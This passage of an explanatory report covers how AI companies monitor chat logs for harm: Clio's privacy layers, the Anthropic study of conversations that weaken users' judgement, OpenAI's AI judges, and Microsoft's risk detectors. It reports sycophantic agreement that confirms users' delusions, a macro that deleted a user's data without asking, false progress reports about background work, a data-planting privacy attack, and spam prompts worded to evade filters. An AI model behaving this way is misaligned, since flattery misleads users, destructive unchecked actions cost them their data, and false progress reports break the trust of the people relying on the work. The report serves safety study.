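Clio removes private details at four points. The model that summarises conversations leaves them out. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so Marta's conversation appears only if enough other people asked for something similar. The model that names the remaining clusters also leaves out private details. Finally, another model reads the descriptions and deletes any that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to protect a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

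Anthropic tested Clio's privacy layers on 5,000 conversations, using a model that scored text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first summary, that fell to about 1.5%, and no cluster description scored below 4. The scoring model correctly scored about 98% of 1,237 test examples, roughly half of which contained invented private details.

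This is a good result from a small test. Tamkin and colleagues assume about 100 conversations per cluster in their cost estimate. At that size, 5,000 conversations would produce only about 50 clusters. By the rule of three, finding no leaks in 50 clusters is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 6%.

The four layers also provide no formal guarantee. The best-known one is differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect what an analysis publishes. For any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results E, it requires

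Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ,

where M is the analysis and ε and δ are small numbers chosen in advance. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including Marta's conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely, so the results reveal very little about her. Analysts often meet this standard by adding random noise to counts. Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to apply to Clio's rich written descriptions, so Clio depends on language models following an instruction to omit private details. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, point out that this may or may not work with future models.

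Their own system does provide the guarantee. It adds noise to the cluster centres and sizes, selects common keywords from a list of about 200, and writes each description from those keywords alone. The results are less detailed, and the loss may be worst for the new problems Clio is meant to find, because the list may have no keywords for them.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed that the missing guarantee matters. They ran a local copy of Clio on public chats mixed with invented medical ones, then tested whether an outsider could learn a patient's disease from the cluster descriptions by planting conversations in the data and using a few facts they already knew about the patient. With Claude models and 1,000 chats, the attack identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess.

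Larger samples were safer. In a version where the attacker knew five symptoms and answered only when certain, the attack succeeded against 26% of patients when the sample had 1,000 chats, but only 2% when it had 100,000. These tests did not include Clio's final privacy check, but in separate tests, automatic checks of this kind missed major leaks.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it, but its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says the difficulty of planting conversations is "far out of proportion to the reward". An attacker would not know in advance when Anthropic was collecting its sample, and the planted chats would have to survive random selection and human checks. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to attack the cluster descriptions it was about to publish. They could not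 identify any users but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit did not adequately rule out their attack. Marta's secrets are probably safe from a stranger who has only the published data, but nobody has shown they are safe from a well-funded attacker.

### Accuracy and cost

Tamkin and colleagues tested each stage by hand on real conversations and the whole system on synthetic ones.

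| What they checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering ordinary topics | 19,476 synthetic chats on 20 topics | 94% correct, against 5% for guessing |
| Recovering concerning topics | 19,488 synthetic chats on 18 topics | 84% correct |
| Summaries | 200 real chats | 96% accurate |
| Placement in clusters | 5,904 assignments | about 3% did not clearly belong |
| Claude's concern scores against people's | 200 real chats | rank correlation of 0.84 |

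For the synthetic tests, Claude wrote conversations on known topics. Clio summarised and clustered them without access to the topics, then received the list and only had to match each cluster to a topic on it. The 94% therefore shows that Clio sorts conversations well, but not that it would discover a topic missing from the list. Each topic also had nearly 1,000 conversations on average, far more than a rare harm would. When Clio had to create its own categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics in a category that also covered fixing technology.

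Clio's accuracy was above 92% in all 15 languages tested, including Portuguese. It was lower on concerning topics, such as making illegal drugs, which matter most for safety. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the synthetic chats worse.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81, of which $45.00 paid for the first summaries. People would need more than 8,000 hours to read that many conversations, at five minutes per conversation. At these prices, a company with 100 million conversations a day could process them all for about $49,000 a day. The estimate assumes that conversations average about 750 words and that the system answers one question about each. A million-word conversation like Allan Brooks's would cost far more.

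### What Anthropic found with it

Anthropic uses a different version of Clio for safety work, without minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check. A few authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts, and designated members of the safety team can then read conversations flagged as breaking the rules. Anthropic discloses this in the paper and in its help page for users, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* The promise that no employee sees the raw chats covers only research and general usage analysis.

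Clio's clearest success was helping to find a spam network. Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (2024), reports that in late September 2024 staff found automated accounts using similar prompts to generate text for manipulating search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged each one separately would have had nothing to flag. Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* reports that the prompts were also worded carefully, apparently to get past Anthropic's usual filters. But so many accounts asked for keywords on the same topic that their requests formed a large cluster, and Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating.

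Staff also used Clio to find accounts that used one complex prompt to produce sexual role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. In all these cases, people were abusing Claude. Tamkin and colleagues do not report finding any comparable case of Claude harming an ordinary user.

Anthropic also runs Clio when it thinks unforeseen problems may arise. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and analysts used Clio to group a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. They used the results to refine safety measures and act against some accounts, but the paper does not name any harm that testing had missed.

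Before the US elections that November, Claude picked out conversations about American politics and voting, and Clio clustered them. Most clusters that Tamkin and colleagues describe were harmless, such as explaining how the political system works. Staff investigated the suspicious ones with further Clio runs and some manual review. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material. Anthropic already prohibited this, so the bottom-up search mainly helped with enforcement in this case.

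The third use is finding conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers miss or flag by mistake. Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning 500,000 conversations were, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the clusters where they disagreed helped identify the classifiers' errors.

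The classifiers were probably raising false alarms where they flagged much more than Claude's ratings suggested. They flagged people seeking advice on their own CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information, as well as programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons. They were probably missing violations where Claude's ratings were higher. They often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked for a translation, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

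Comparing Claude's concern scores with the classifiers' flags shows a company where to look, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both make. For example, a calm conversation about mathematics like Allan Brooks's might get a low score and no flag, and be placed in a cluster about mathematical theories. Claude's ratings also served as the correct answers, although they matched people's judgements imperfectly.

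### What clustering misses

Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is poorly suited to finding rare harms. Suppose Claude gives a certain kind of dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, and a research run drops clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. A sample of one million would contain about ten cases, so even if they all formed one cluster, Clio would discard it. They probably would not form one, because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster and would likely scatter the ten among large clusters whose names describe what the other members have in common. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

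Anthropic's companion method for individual cases, hierarchical summarization, summarises interactions and flags potentially harmful ones for human review. Anthropic gives the model that does this a list of possible harms, but also instructs it to flag openly harmful use that the list does not describe.

The published studies also leave out whole groups of users. The 2024 results cover people with free and Pro accounts but not business customers, including companies that build products on Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, or API. They therefore omit people who use an airline's Claude-based help desk, for example, who may not know that they are talking to Claude. Anthropic analyses some API traffic for safety investigations, but it does not publish those results, and some customers' contracts exempt them from this analysis.

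The model that reads the conversations can also miss sarcasm or invent details, and it sometimes omits requests from a long conversation. Clio puts each conversation into only one cluster, though Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that about 10% of chats on its Claude.ai website covered several topics. If Marta had asked for a dinner recipe and then mentioned that she could not afford to eat, Clio might have filed the conversation under cooking.

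Mistakes are especially likely when a question assumes an answer. If an analyst asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will always find a fault. The instructions for naming clusters add to the problem by encouraging Claude to describe harmful behaviour plainly, so ordinary legal guidance may appear as "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". This bias helps analysts notice problems but makes the problems look more common and serious than they are.

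Two runs of Clio on the same data will also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. It used such classifiers in its later study of 1.5 million conversations, which looked for chats that weaken users' judgement.

Even if Clio worked perfectly, its findings would depend on the questions that analysts chose. Clustering users' requests revealed spammers because the spam was visible in the requests. This wouldn't work for sycophancy, which is visible only in Claude's answers, so an analyst has to think of asking whether Claude ever disagrees. OpenAI's later search for unexpected failures uses AI judges and focuses on the model's behaviour rather than users' requests. Clio still reduces how much a company has to foresee, because an analyst can ask a broad question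 without first defining a specific harm.

### The surveillance objection

A system that sorts millions of private conversations by subject could help a company or a government find critics, union organisers or people seeking abortions. Tamkin and colleagues accept that misuse of Clio could threaten privacy and civil liberties, and that some users may find its existence invasive. Civil society groups that Anthropic consulted raised the question of government access to data.

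Anthropic replies that it restricts who can use Clio, collects and keeps as little data as possible, and does not support analysis by location. It says it published the design so that people would know about the system, and that clustering was already widely available. It also argues that Clio can reduce intrusion, because correcting false alarms means interfering less with people who have done nothing wrong.

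The last point is persuasive, and Clio is less intrusive than having staff read a million chats. But the other protections depend mostly on Anthropic's policies. The company can easily remove two of the four privacy layers when it has a reason to, as it did for the safety version, and users cannot check which reasons it accepts.

A newer product has drawn a similar complaint. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) announced reports that show employers what work is happening in Claude and where. Wilkins (2026) called this workplace surveillance in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*. The reports are separate from Clio, but they also raise the question of who may see summaries of other people's conversations.

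### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic now uses Clio regularly. Liu and colleagues note that researchers applied it to more than four million conversations in 2025 to learn which economic tasks people use Claude for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes how investigators combined Clio with hierarchical summarization and classifiers to find and ban several accounts, including one that ran political influence campaigns for clients. In 2026 Anthropic used Clio to study whether its Claude Mythos Preview model has something like emotions. According to *Clio*, an entry in an online index to that model's safety document, the company used clusters of real conversations to help generate 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in one test.

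The largest change is that outside researchers can now design some of the studies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams received cluster descriptions and counts but no conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block unwelcome findings. It withheld or edited less than 5% of the clusters in each study, mainly those describing how users had got around its safeguards.

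The Stanford team found that in more than half of conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. People did this most often when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. Marta's letter would be an example. If the finding is right, Claude's mistakes could matter in a large share of its conversations. But the finding depends on Claude's judgement of what counts as consequential, and the 2024 accuracy tests covered only conversation topics.

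The pilot also showed how hard it is to correct a badly worded question when nobody can read the chats. Anthropic's researchers revise their questions over several weeks. The outside teams tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check each answer against the original text. But WildChat users use chatbots more casually and creatively than Claude's users do, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's conversations. Anthropic withheld all results for one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had made the cluster descriptions misleading.

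## Anthropic's study of chats that weaken users' judgement

Some harms build up over a long conversation without any single message looking wrong. Asking a chatbot how to answer a partner's text is ordinary, but someone who asks fifty times and sends every suggestion unchanged has largely stopped speaking for themselves. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which tried to measure such harms by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might be distorting people's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate sample, users rated the riskier conversations higher than average.

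### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Suppose Nadia's brother has not answered her messages since they argued about their mother's care, and she asks Claude what is going on. The conversation could harm her judgement in three ways.

- **Reality distortion:** Claude tells her that her brother is clearly a narcissist who is punishing her. In fact he is ill, so she now believes something false.
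- **Value judgement distortion:** Claude declares that she owes nothing to people who disrespect her. Nadia has always put family before pride, but she adopts the verdict anyway.
- **Action distortion:** Claude writes a message cutting off contact, and she sends it as written although it does not express what she wants.

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that any of these things happens. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS is not disempowered. Deferring to an expert does not count either, unless it leads to false beliefs or to choices that don't fit the person's values.

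The definition depends on the philosophical position that people must discover their values for themselves. On this view, even a well-meant verdict from Claude can disempower someone by replacing their own judgement. Readers who think some moral questions have right answers may be less troubled when Claude gives one.

A transcript seldom shows what a person really values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescription and much of what the patient understands about the illness, so harm is possible even if the doctor behaves perfectly.

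Anthropic's study classifies the harm as "actualized" when the user's words suggest it happened. For beliefs, the user must express real conviction about something false, or report acting on it. For values and actions, the user must also regret or disown the result, and connect it to Claude's influence.

### How Claude graded the conversations

The sample came from ordinary consumer use of Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were purely technical or factual and those where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each one for all three kinds of distortion. The researchers used Clio's method to produce descriptions of groups of similar conversations, and read those instead of the chats.

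The table describes the grades and gives their approximate frequency among all 1.5 million conversations.

| Kind | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude lets a minor error pass (1 in 60) | Claude supports a questionable belief (1 in 245) | Claude confirms a delusion or invents facts (1 in 1,300) |
| Value judgements | The user sometimes asks for Claude's moral opinion (1 in 70) | The user regularly lets Claude decide what is right (1 in 210) | The user systematically hands over moral judgement (1 in 2,100) |
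| Actions | The user seeks direction on minor decisions (1 in 47) | The user repeatedly delegates significant decisions (1 in 113) | The user delegates decisions across many areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

Opus also had to consider how often a pattern recurred, how much was at stake, how confidently Claude spoke and whether the user pushed back. Role-play did not count as reality distortion if the user knew it was role-play. The rules produce some odd results in edge cases. Submitting a science essay written by Claude does not count as action distortion, but submitting an ethics essay written by Claude does, because the subject involves values.

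To check the grades, one person labelled 50 English conversations for the three distortions and four related risk factors, making 350 labels in all. Opus gave exactly the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases.

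Grading errors of a single level can greatly distort the counts for the rarest grades. The published rates imply that, in a million conversations, about 8,800 have moderate potential for action distortion and 170 have severe potential. If Opus graded 2% of the moderate ones a level too high, it would add about 180 false severe cases, more than the total reported. Errors in the other direction would offset some of these, but a sample of 50 conversations is too small to show how the errors balance. The severe figure for beliefs is less sensitive to these errors, since Opus would have to grade about 19% of the moderate cases too high to produce all of it.

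In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, the screening model also discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have graded moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, and the figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude. Still, the descriptions leave little doubt that seriously worrying conversations occur.

### What the worrying conversations had in common

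In one group of severe cases, users described being followed or watched, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". It treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of a conspiracy. These conversations often ran to 30 or 50 exchanges, and the user's story grew after each confirmation. Across the moderate and severe cases of reality distortion, Claude most often contributed by agreeing too readily and rarely by making things up.

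In value judgement distortion, Claude typically judged people it knew only from the user's account, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". When the distortion involved actions, the most common pattern was for Claude to write a complete script for the user. Some users got word-for-word romantic messages, including emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. These conversations usually stayed at a steady level instead of escalating, as users came back for another judgement or another message.

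Users mostly asked for this help and seldom objected to it. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but will not be enough, because part of the problem is that users voluntarily hand over their judgement and Claude goes along with it.

The risk varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. For software development, which made up about 40% of use, the rate was below 1%.

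Sharma and colleagues also graded four "amplifying factors", which are not harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Strong emotional attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, an inability to function without it in 1 in 2,500, and submission to it as an authority in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential was generally more common in conversations where any of these factors was more severe.

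That link is partly built into the definitions, because being unable to manage basic activities without AI is a sign of both severe dependency and severe action distortion. The same model also graded both from the same text. The authority grades had a more basic fault, since the second most common pattern among the flagged conversations was users making Claude call them "Master", the reverse of the intended pattern.

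### Why the rate rose during 2025

Anthropic stores conversations that users rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues used 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 to study trends. The share with moderate or severe potential to weaken users' judgement rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

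Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, so the new models may have contributed. But the increase continued gradually over several months, which the release alone would not explain. More vulnerable people may have started using Claude or rating its answers, or existing users may have become more willing to confide in it.

The rate can also rise while the number of worrying conversations stays the same. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 40 are worrying and 300 are complaints about broken code. If a better model eliminates the complaints, the same 40 conversations make up 5.7% of the remaining 700 instead of 4% of 1,000.

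A shift towards riskier topics cannot fully explain the increase, because rates also rose within those topics. The data do not show how much of the rest came from changes in Claude, in its users or in who gives ratings. Anthropic could measure Claude's contribution by having older and newer models answer the same saved messages. The company says that sycophancy has declined with each generation of Claude, which makes it less likely that the models simply got worse.

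### Why users liked the riskier conversations

Users gave a thumbs-up to about 80% of all the rated conversations. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. A confident answer that takes the user's side is pleasant, and its harm may come later or never become obvious.

Ratings fell well below average, however, for actualized distortion of values and actions, where users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice. The researchers identified these cases largely by looking for regret, so low ratings were almost guaranteed by definition. The result for values probably also rests on few examples, since the classifier found none in the main sample of 1.5 million chats.

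People who had apparently adopted false beliefs (actualized reality distortion) still gave their conversations above-average ratings, and many thanked Claude for opening their eyes. A company that searched for harm by reading conversations with a thumbs-down would tend to miss these users.

Timing may explain some of the higher ratings for risky conversations. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 76% to 84%, and risky conversations became more common. For example, if users liked 76% of conversations in an early month and 84% in a late one, regardless of content, the average across equal numbers from each month would be 80%. If three-quarters of the risky conversations came from the late month, their average would be 82%, even though users did not prefer them. Sharma and colleagues report that the higher ratings held across topics, but they do not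 report a comparison within each month.

If the preference is real, a company that trains on such ratings could make the problem worse, as OpenAI did with flattery in April 2025. A preference model scores answers by how well people are likely to receive them. Sharma and colleagues tested a standard one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to draw disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall, so the model neither strongly rewarded the behaviour nor discouraged it.

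The examples from this test also show how fine the distinction can be. In one, a parent asks whether to give in to a three-year-old who is screaming for more television. Both answers advise keeping the television off and suggest almost the same words to say. The grader rated one answer as disempowering because it gave orders, while the other added that the parent knew the child best. That phrase seems unlikely to make much difference to a parent during a tantrum, though a habit of giving orders might matter over many months.

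### From a transcript to someone's life

A transcript alone may not show whether a chat harmed the user. Suppose Claude told Nadia that her brother was abusive and that she should stop speaking to him. The advice may have protected her if he was abusive, or needlessly estranged her from him if he wasn't. Claude had only her side of the story, so the transcript could be identical in both cases, and the model grading the conversation had no other information. Nadia may also have phoned a friend afterward and ignored the advice.

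The study's actualized cases come closer to evidence of harm. Opus detected signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of actualized action distortion in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some users said they had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others had sent messages written by Claude and immediately regretted it, saying "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, since people who regret a message may never return to tell Claude. But the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to refine these classifiers with, so false alarms could instead have made the rates too high.

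Even when a user describes real damage, the chat does not show whether it would have happened without Claude. Someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them may have believed it for years, and might have found agreement elsewhere. The researchers did not contact users or compare them with similar people who had received more careful answers.

Sharma and colleagues cite two experiments on how conversations with AI affect people. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that talking to a sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair real conflicts with others. In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025), people readily followed an AI's personal advice but gained no lasting improvement in well-being. These results make it plausible that the conversations Anthropic flagged affect what people do, but they do not show how many people are harmed.

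Another problem is that the study graded each conversation separately. Someone who opened a new chat every morning to ask how to live could appear as a long series of mild cases, and one troubled person might account for dozens of severe ones. The figure of 1 in 1,300 is therefore a share of conversations, not users. It cannot be compared with OpenAI's similar-looking figure of 0.07% for psychosis and mania, which counts users in a week.

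All the conversations came from Claude's consumer service. Other chatbots behave differently and attract different users, so their rates could be much higher or lower. Anthropic was also studying its own product. Two of the four authors worked there, and Claude Opus 4.5 did the grading. That model had also taken part in about 13% of the conversations, and a model may be too lenient when grading answers like its own. However, the company published unflattering findings, along with the grading instructions so that others could use them.

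Outsiders cannot easily check the rates with public data. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a collection of 129,584 publicly shared conversations, of which only 911 were with Claude. If severe reality distortion occurs in 1 in 1,300 conversations, a random sample of 911 would have about an even chance of containing no severe cases. People also choose which chats to share, so this sample is not random.

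### Anthropic's response and later research

The paper acknowledges most of these limitations and calls for user interviews, randomized trials and studies that follow people across several conversations. Anthropic also acknowledged that its safeguards worked mainly on individual exchanges and might miss patterns that develop over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains how harm can build up even if a test before release shows that no single answer can do much. A user who comes to trust the chatbot stops checking its answers, so each later answer has more influence.

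In the spring of 2026 Anthropic studied about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. According to *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't. Users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations that imitated this pressure and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7. In tests on relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The company notes that much else had changed between the two models, so it cannot say how much the new training helped.

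This study had the same limitation as the first. Anthropic wrote that it could not tell from transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead of Claude. It proposed following up with users through Anthropic Interviewer, which uses Claude to conduct interviews. Anthropic says it may combine people's interview answers with summaries of how they use Claude, which could link a type of conversation to what happened afterwards.

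Interviews should work fairly well for people who regret a message they sent, but they will work less well for false beliefs, because most people in the study who had adopted one still held it. A researcher would need to hear from someone other than Nadia to learn that she was wrong about her brother.

Other researchers have since studied related questions. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) links the study's categories to lessons on using AI well, but does not measure them again. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) uses 20-turn test conversations to examine how different chatbots encourage or resist delusional thinking. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), the models tested scored relatively low on giving information in ways that preserve users' autonomy. This result supports the idea that the problem extends beyond Claude, but ImpactBench and *LLM Spirals of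 Delusion* both test how chatbots behave, not what happens to their users.

A closer replication would apply the published grading instructions to new conversations. Other AI companies could do this with their own users' conversations, and outside researchers could do it through Anthropic's 2026 pilot. The Stanford and Oxford teams each studied about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. At the published rate, a sample of that size would contain roughly 190 severe cases of reality distortion. To make the check independent, the researchers would also need a grader other than Claude and some conversations that people had agreed to let them read.

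## OpenAI's use of AI judges to find unexpected failures

In early 2026 OpenAI published a method for finding harms that, unlike Anthropic's study of weakened judgement, doesn't start with a list of harms to count. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened, then assess whether ChatGPT was the cause. Sheahan, who developed the method, reasons that people react when a model fails them, even if they don't realise anything has gone wrong.

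### From a change of mood to a diagnosis

The judges are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They read old conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. A judge first looks for signs that the user became more upset, annoyed or discouraged. It then considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that could explain the change. If so, it describes the failure, quotes the evidence, and rates the severity from 0 (nothing wrong) to 7 (the worst). Finally, the models group the failures into themes, much as Clio groups users' requests.

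The judge has to rule out other causes. A user may be upset because ChatGPT correctly told them that their visa had expired, or because of a quarrel that has nothing to do with the chatbot.

Reading whole conversations also exposes faults that can't be seen in any single reply. In one case, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by asking whether to take the next step instead of taking it, until the user told it to stop.

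OpenAI uses the mood of users only to choose conversations to examine, and does not train its models to improve it. Such training would risk repeating the mistake of April 2025, when training on users' approval made ChatGPT flatter them.

### A deleted spreadsheet and imaginary work

One user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro, a small program that runs in a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. The request could have meant clearing cells in particular columns or removing entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed entire rows, without checking what the user meant or providing a backup. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. OpenAI counts this as a minor violation of its Model Spec, which tells models to ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

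This macro could easily have passed a test before release. Suppose the spreadsheet listed one customer per row, and the user wanted to "remove the closed orders in column F". An automatic test would confirm that the closed orders were gone, but might not check that the customers' names and addresses were still there. Only the user knew what the request meant, and the misunderstanding became clear only after the damage was done.

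OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports on a test for accidental data loss, which checks whether the model preserves users' changes when it works on their files. The test covers deletions the model makes itself, so it would not cover code that a person copies into Excel.

In another conversation, ChatGPT said it was working on a task in the background and promised delivery times. The user waited for hours, told it to go faster and asked where the work was. ChatGPT then contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted it could not do the work. The judge inferred from the contradiction that the promises had been false.

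A test that grades one answer would cover only the first promise, which sounds like something a competent assistant would write. To recognize the failure, the grader would have to know that ChatGPT could not keep working after replying. A simulated user would not help much, because it never has to wait. But once a company knows about this failure, it can easily test for it by flagging any promise of later work from a model that cannot do it.

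### How well the judges work

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec. Sheahan does not give the underlying rates. For example, if mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and violations occurred in 2% of those and 1% of the rest, then 100,000 conversations would include 200 violations where mood worsened and 900 elsewhere. Reviewing only the conversations where mood worsened would find violations at about 1.8 times the rate of a random search, but it would miss about four-fifths of them.

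The ratio may also be somewhat too high. If an AI judge decided which conversations broke the rules, an angry complaint could have made it more likely to flag a violation.

The judges also found known differences between models without being told what to look for. GPT-5's failures were more likely than GPT-4o's to involve its tone, which was less colloquial, but GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements. The judges found GPT-5.1 better than GPT-5 at following instructions, keeping a conversation flowing and being honest and correct. These findings matched users' comments on social media and OpenAI's release notes, which is good evidence that the method responds to real differences. However, people had complained publicly about GPT-5's coldness, and a search for unhappy users is especially likely to find that kind of fault.

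OpenAI tested the judges themselves on a mixture of real conversations and ones in which human testers had tried to provoke failures. GPT-5 did better than the older o3 model, which did better than o1. The more capable judges' severity scores were closer to those of human experts, and their F1 scores were higher. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

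Suppose a test set contains 100 real problems, and a judge flags 50 conversations, of which 40 are real problems. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.4, and its F1 is 0.53, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6. F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall, so a judge cannot score well by flagging only the most obvious cases. The better judges gained mainly in recall, which suggests they picked up subtler signs.

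A high F1 on this test does not guarantee a high F1 in live use, because OpenAI deliberately made problems more common in the test than in real traffic, and precision falls when problems are rare. If a judge catches 80% of problems and wrongly flags 10% of harmless conversations, its F1 is 0.84 when half the conversations contain problems but only 0.14 when 1% do. The test is therefore more useful for comparing judges than for estimating how many of their diagnoses will be right in live use.

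### Harmful advice that pleases the user

The judges rely on a decline in the user's mood, so they can miss bad advice that delights the user. Anthropic had found that people rated its riskier conversations above average. The judges might well have missed Allan Brooks's case until he realised that ChatGPT had misled him about his mathematics. Sheahan reports that they sometimes identify failures that the user seems not to have noticed, but even then the user's mood must decline for some reason.

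Two of the published examples show that detection can depend heavily on luck. In one, a user had ChatGPT rewrite increasingly desperate messages asking another person for money, including a request for a gift card, which is a common pattern in romance scams. The search picked out the conversation because the messages mentioned the user's own distress. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch", and the search would probably have missed a scammer who wrote cheerful messages.

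In the other conversation, ChatGPT gave a user step-by-step advice on making a girl cry. The judges found it because the user became anxious about whether she would reply. If the tactics had worked and pleased the user, the search would probably have missed the harm to her.

The method also depends on people staying in the conversation. It finds no reaction from someone who loses a spreadsheet and never returns, or from someone who follows bad medical advice and falls ill a week later.

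### Detecting risk factors in the chatbot's replies

A company can examine what the chatbot writes instead of relying on the user's mood. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, presents detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that might contribute to psychological harm. Four are claims to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body or to feel emotions. The other four are encouraging users to stay for the chatbot's sake (for example, "I like talking to you and I'm not done"), presenting itself as better than human company, promising to agree whatever the evidence, and helping to invade someone's privacy.

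Akpinar and colleagues call these behaviours risk factors because the same reply may harm one person and amuse another. Their detectors analyse the chatbot's replies, so a company has to examine less of what users write.

To train the detectors, the researchers defined each behaviour and had an AI model write prompts to elicit it. They collected 47,062 replies from several chatbots. An AI judge assessed each reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority verdict became the label. Of these labels, 2.7% were positive. One person checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

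The researchers compared several detectors on replies that a person had labelled. One is a simple classifier, which converts a reply into 3,072 numbers and applies a formula for each behaviour. Another is an AI judge, which is slower and more expensive. A third, called a cascade, runs the classifier first and sends only the replies it flags to the judge.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Reduction in judge calls |
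|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 100% |
| AI judge | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 | none |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 73% |

The scores are averages over the eight behaviours. The cascade missed about a quarter of cases, and all the detectors did worst on claims of emotion, with an F1 below 0.6. In more ordinary conversations from the public WildChat collection, the cascade avoided 97% of judge calls because the classifier flagged few replies as suspicious.

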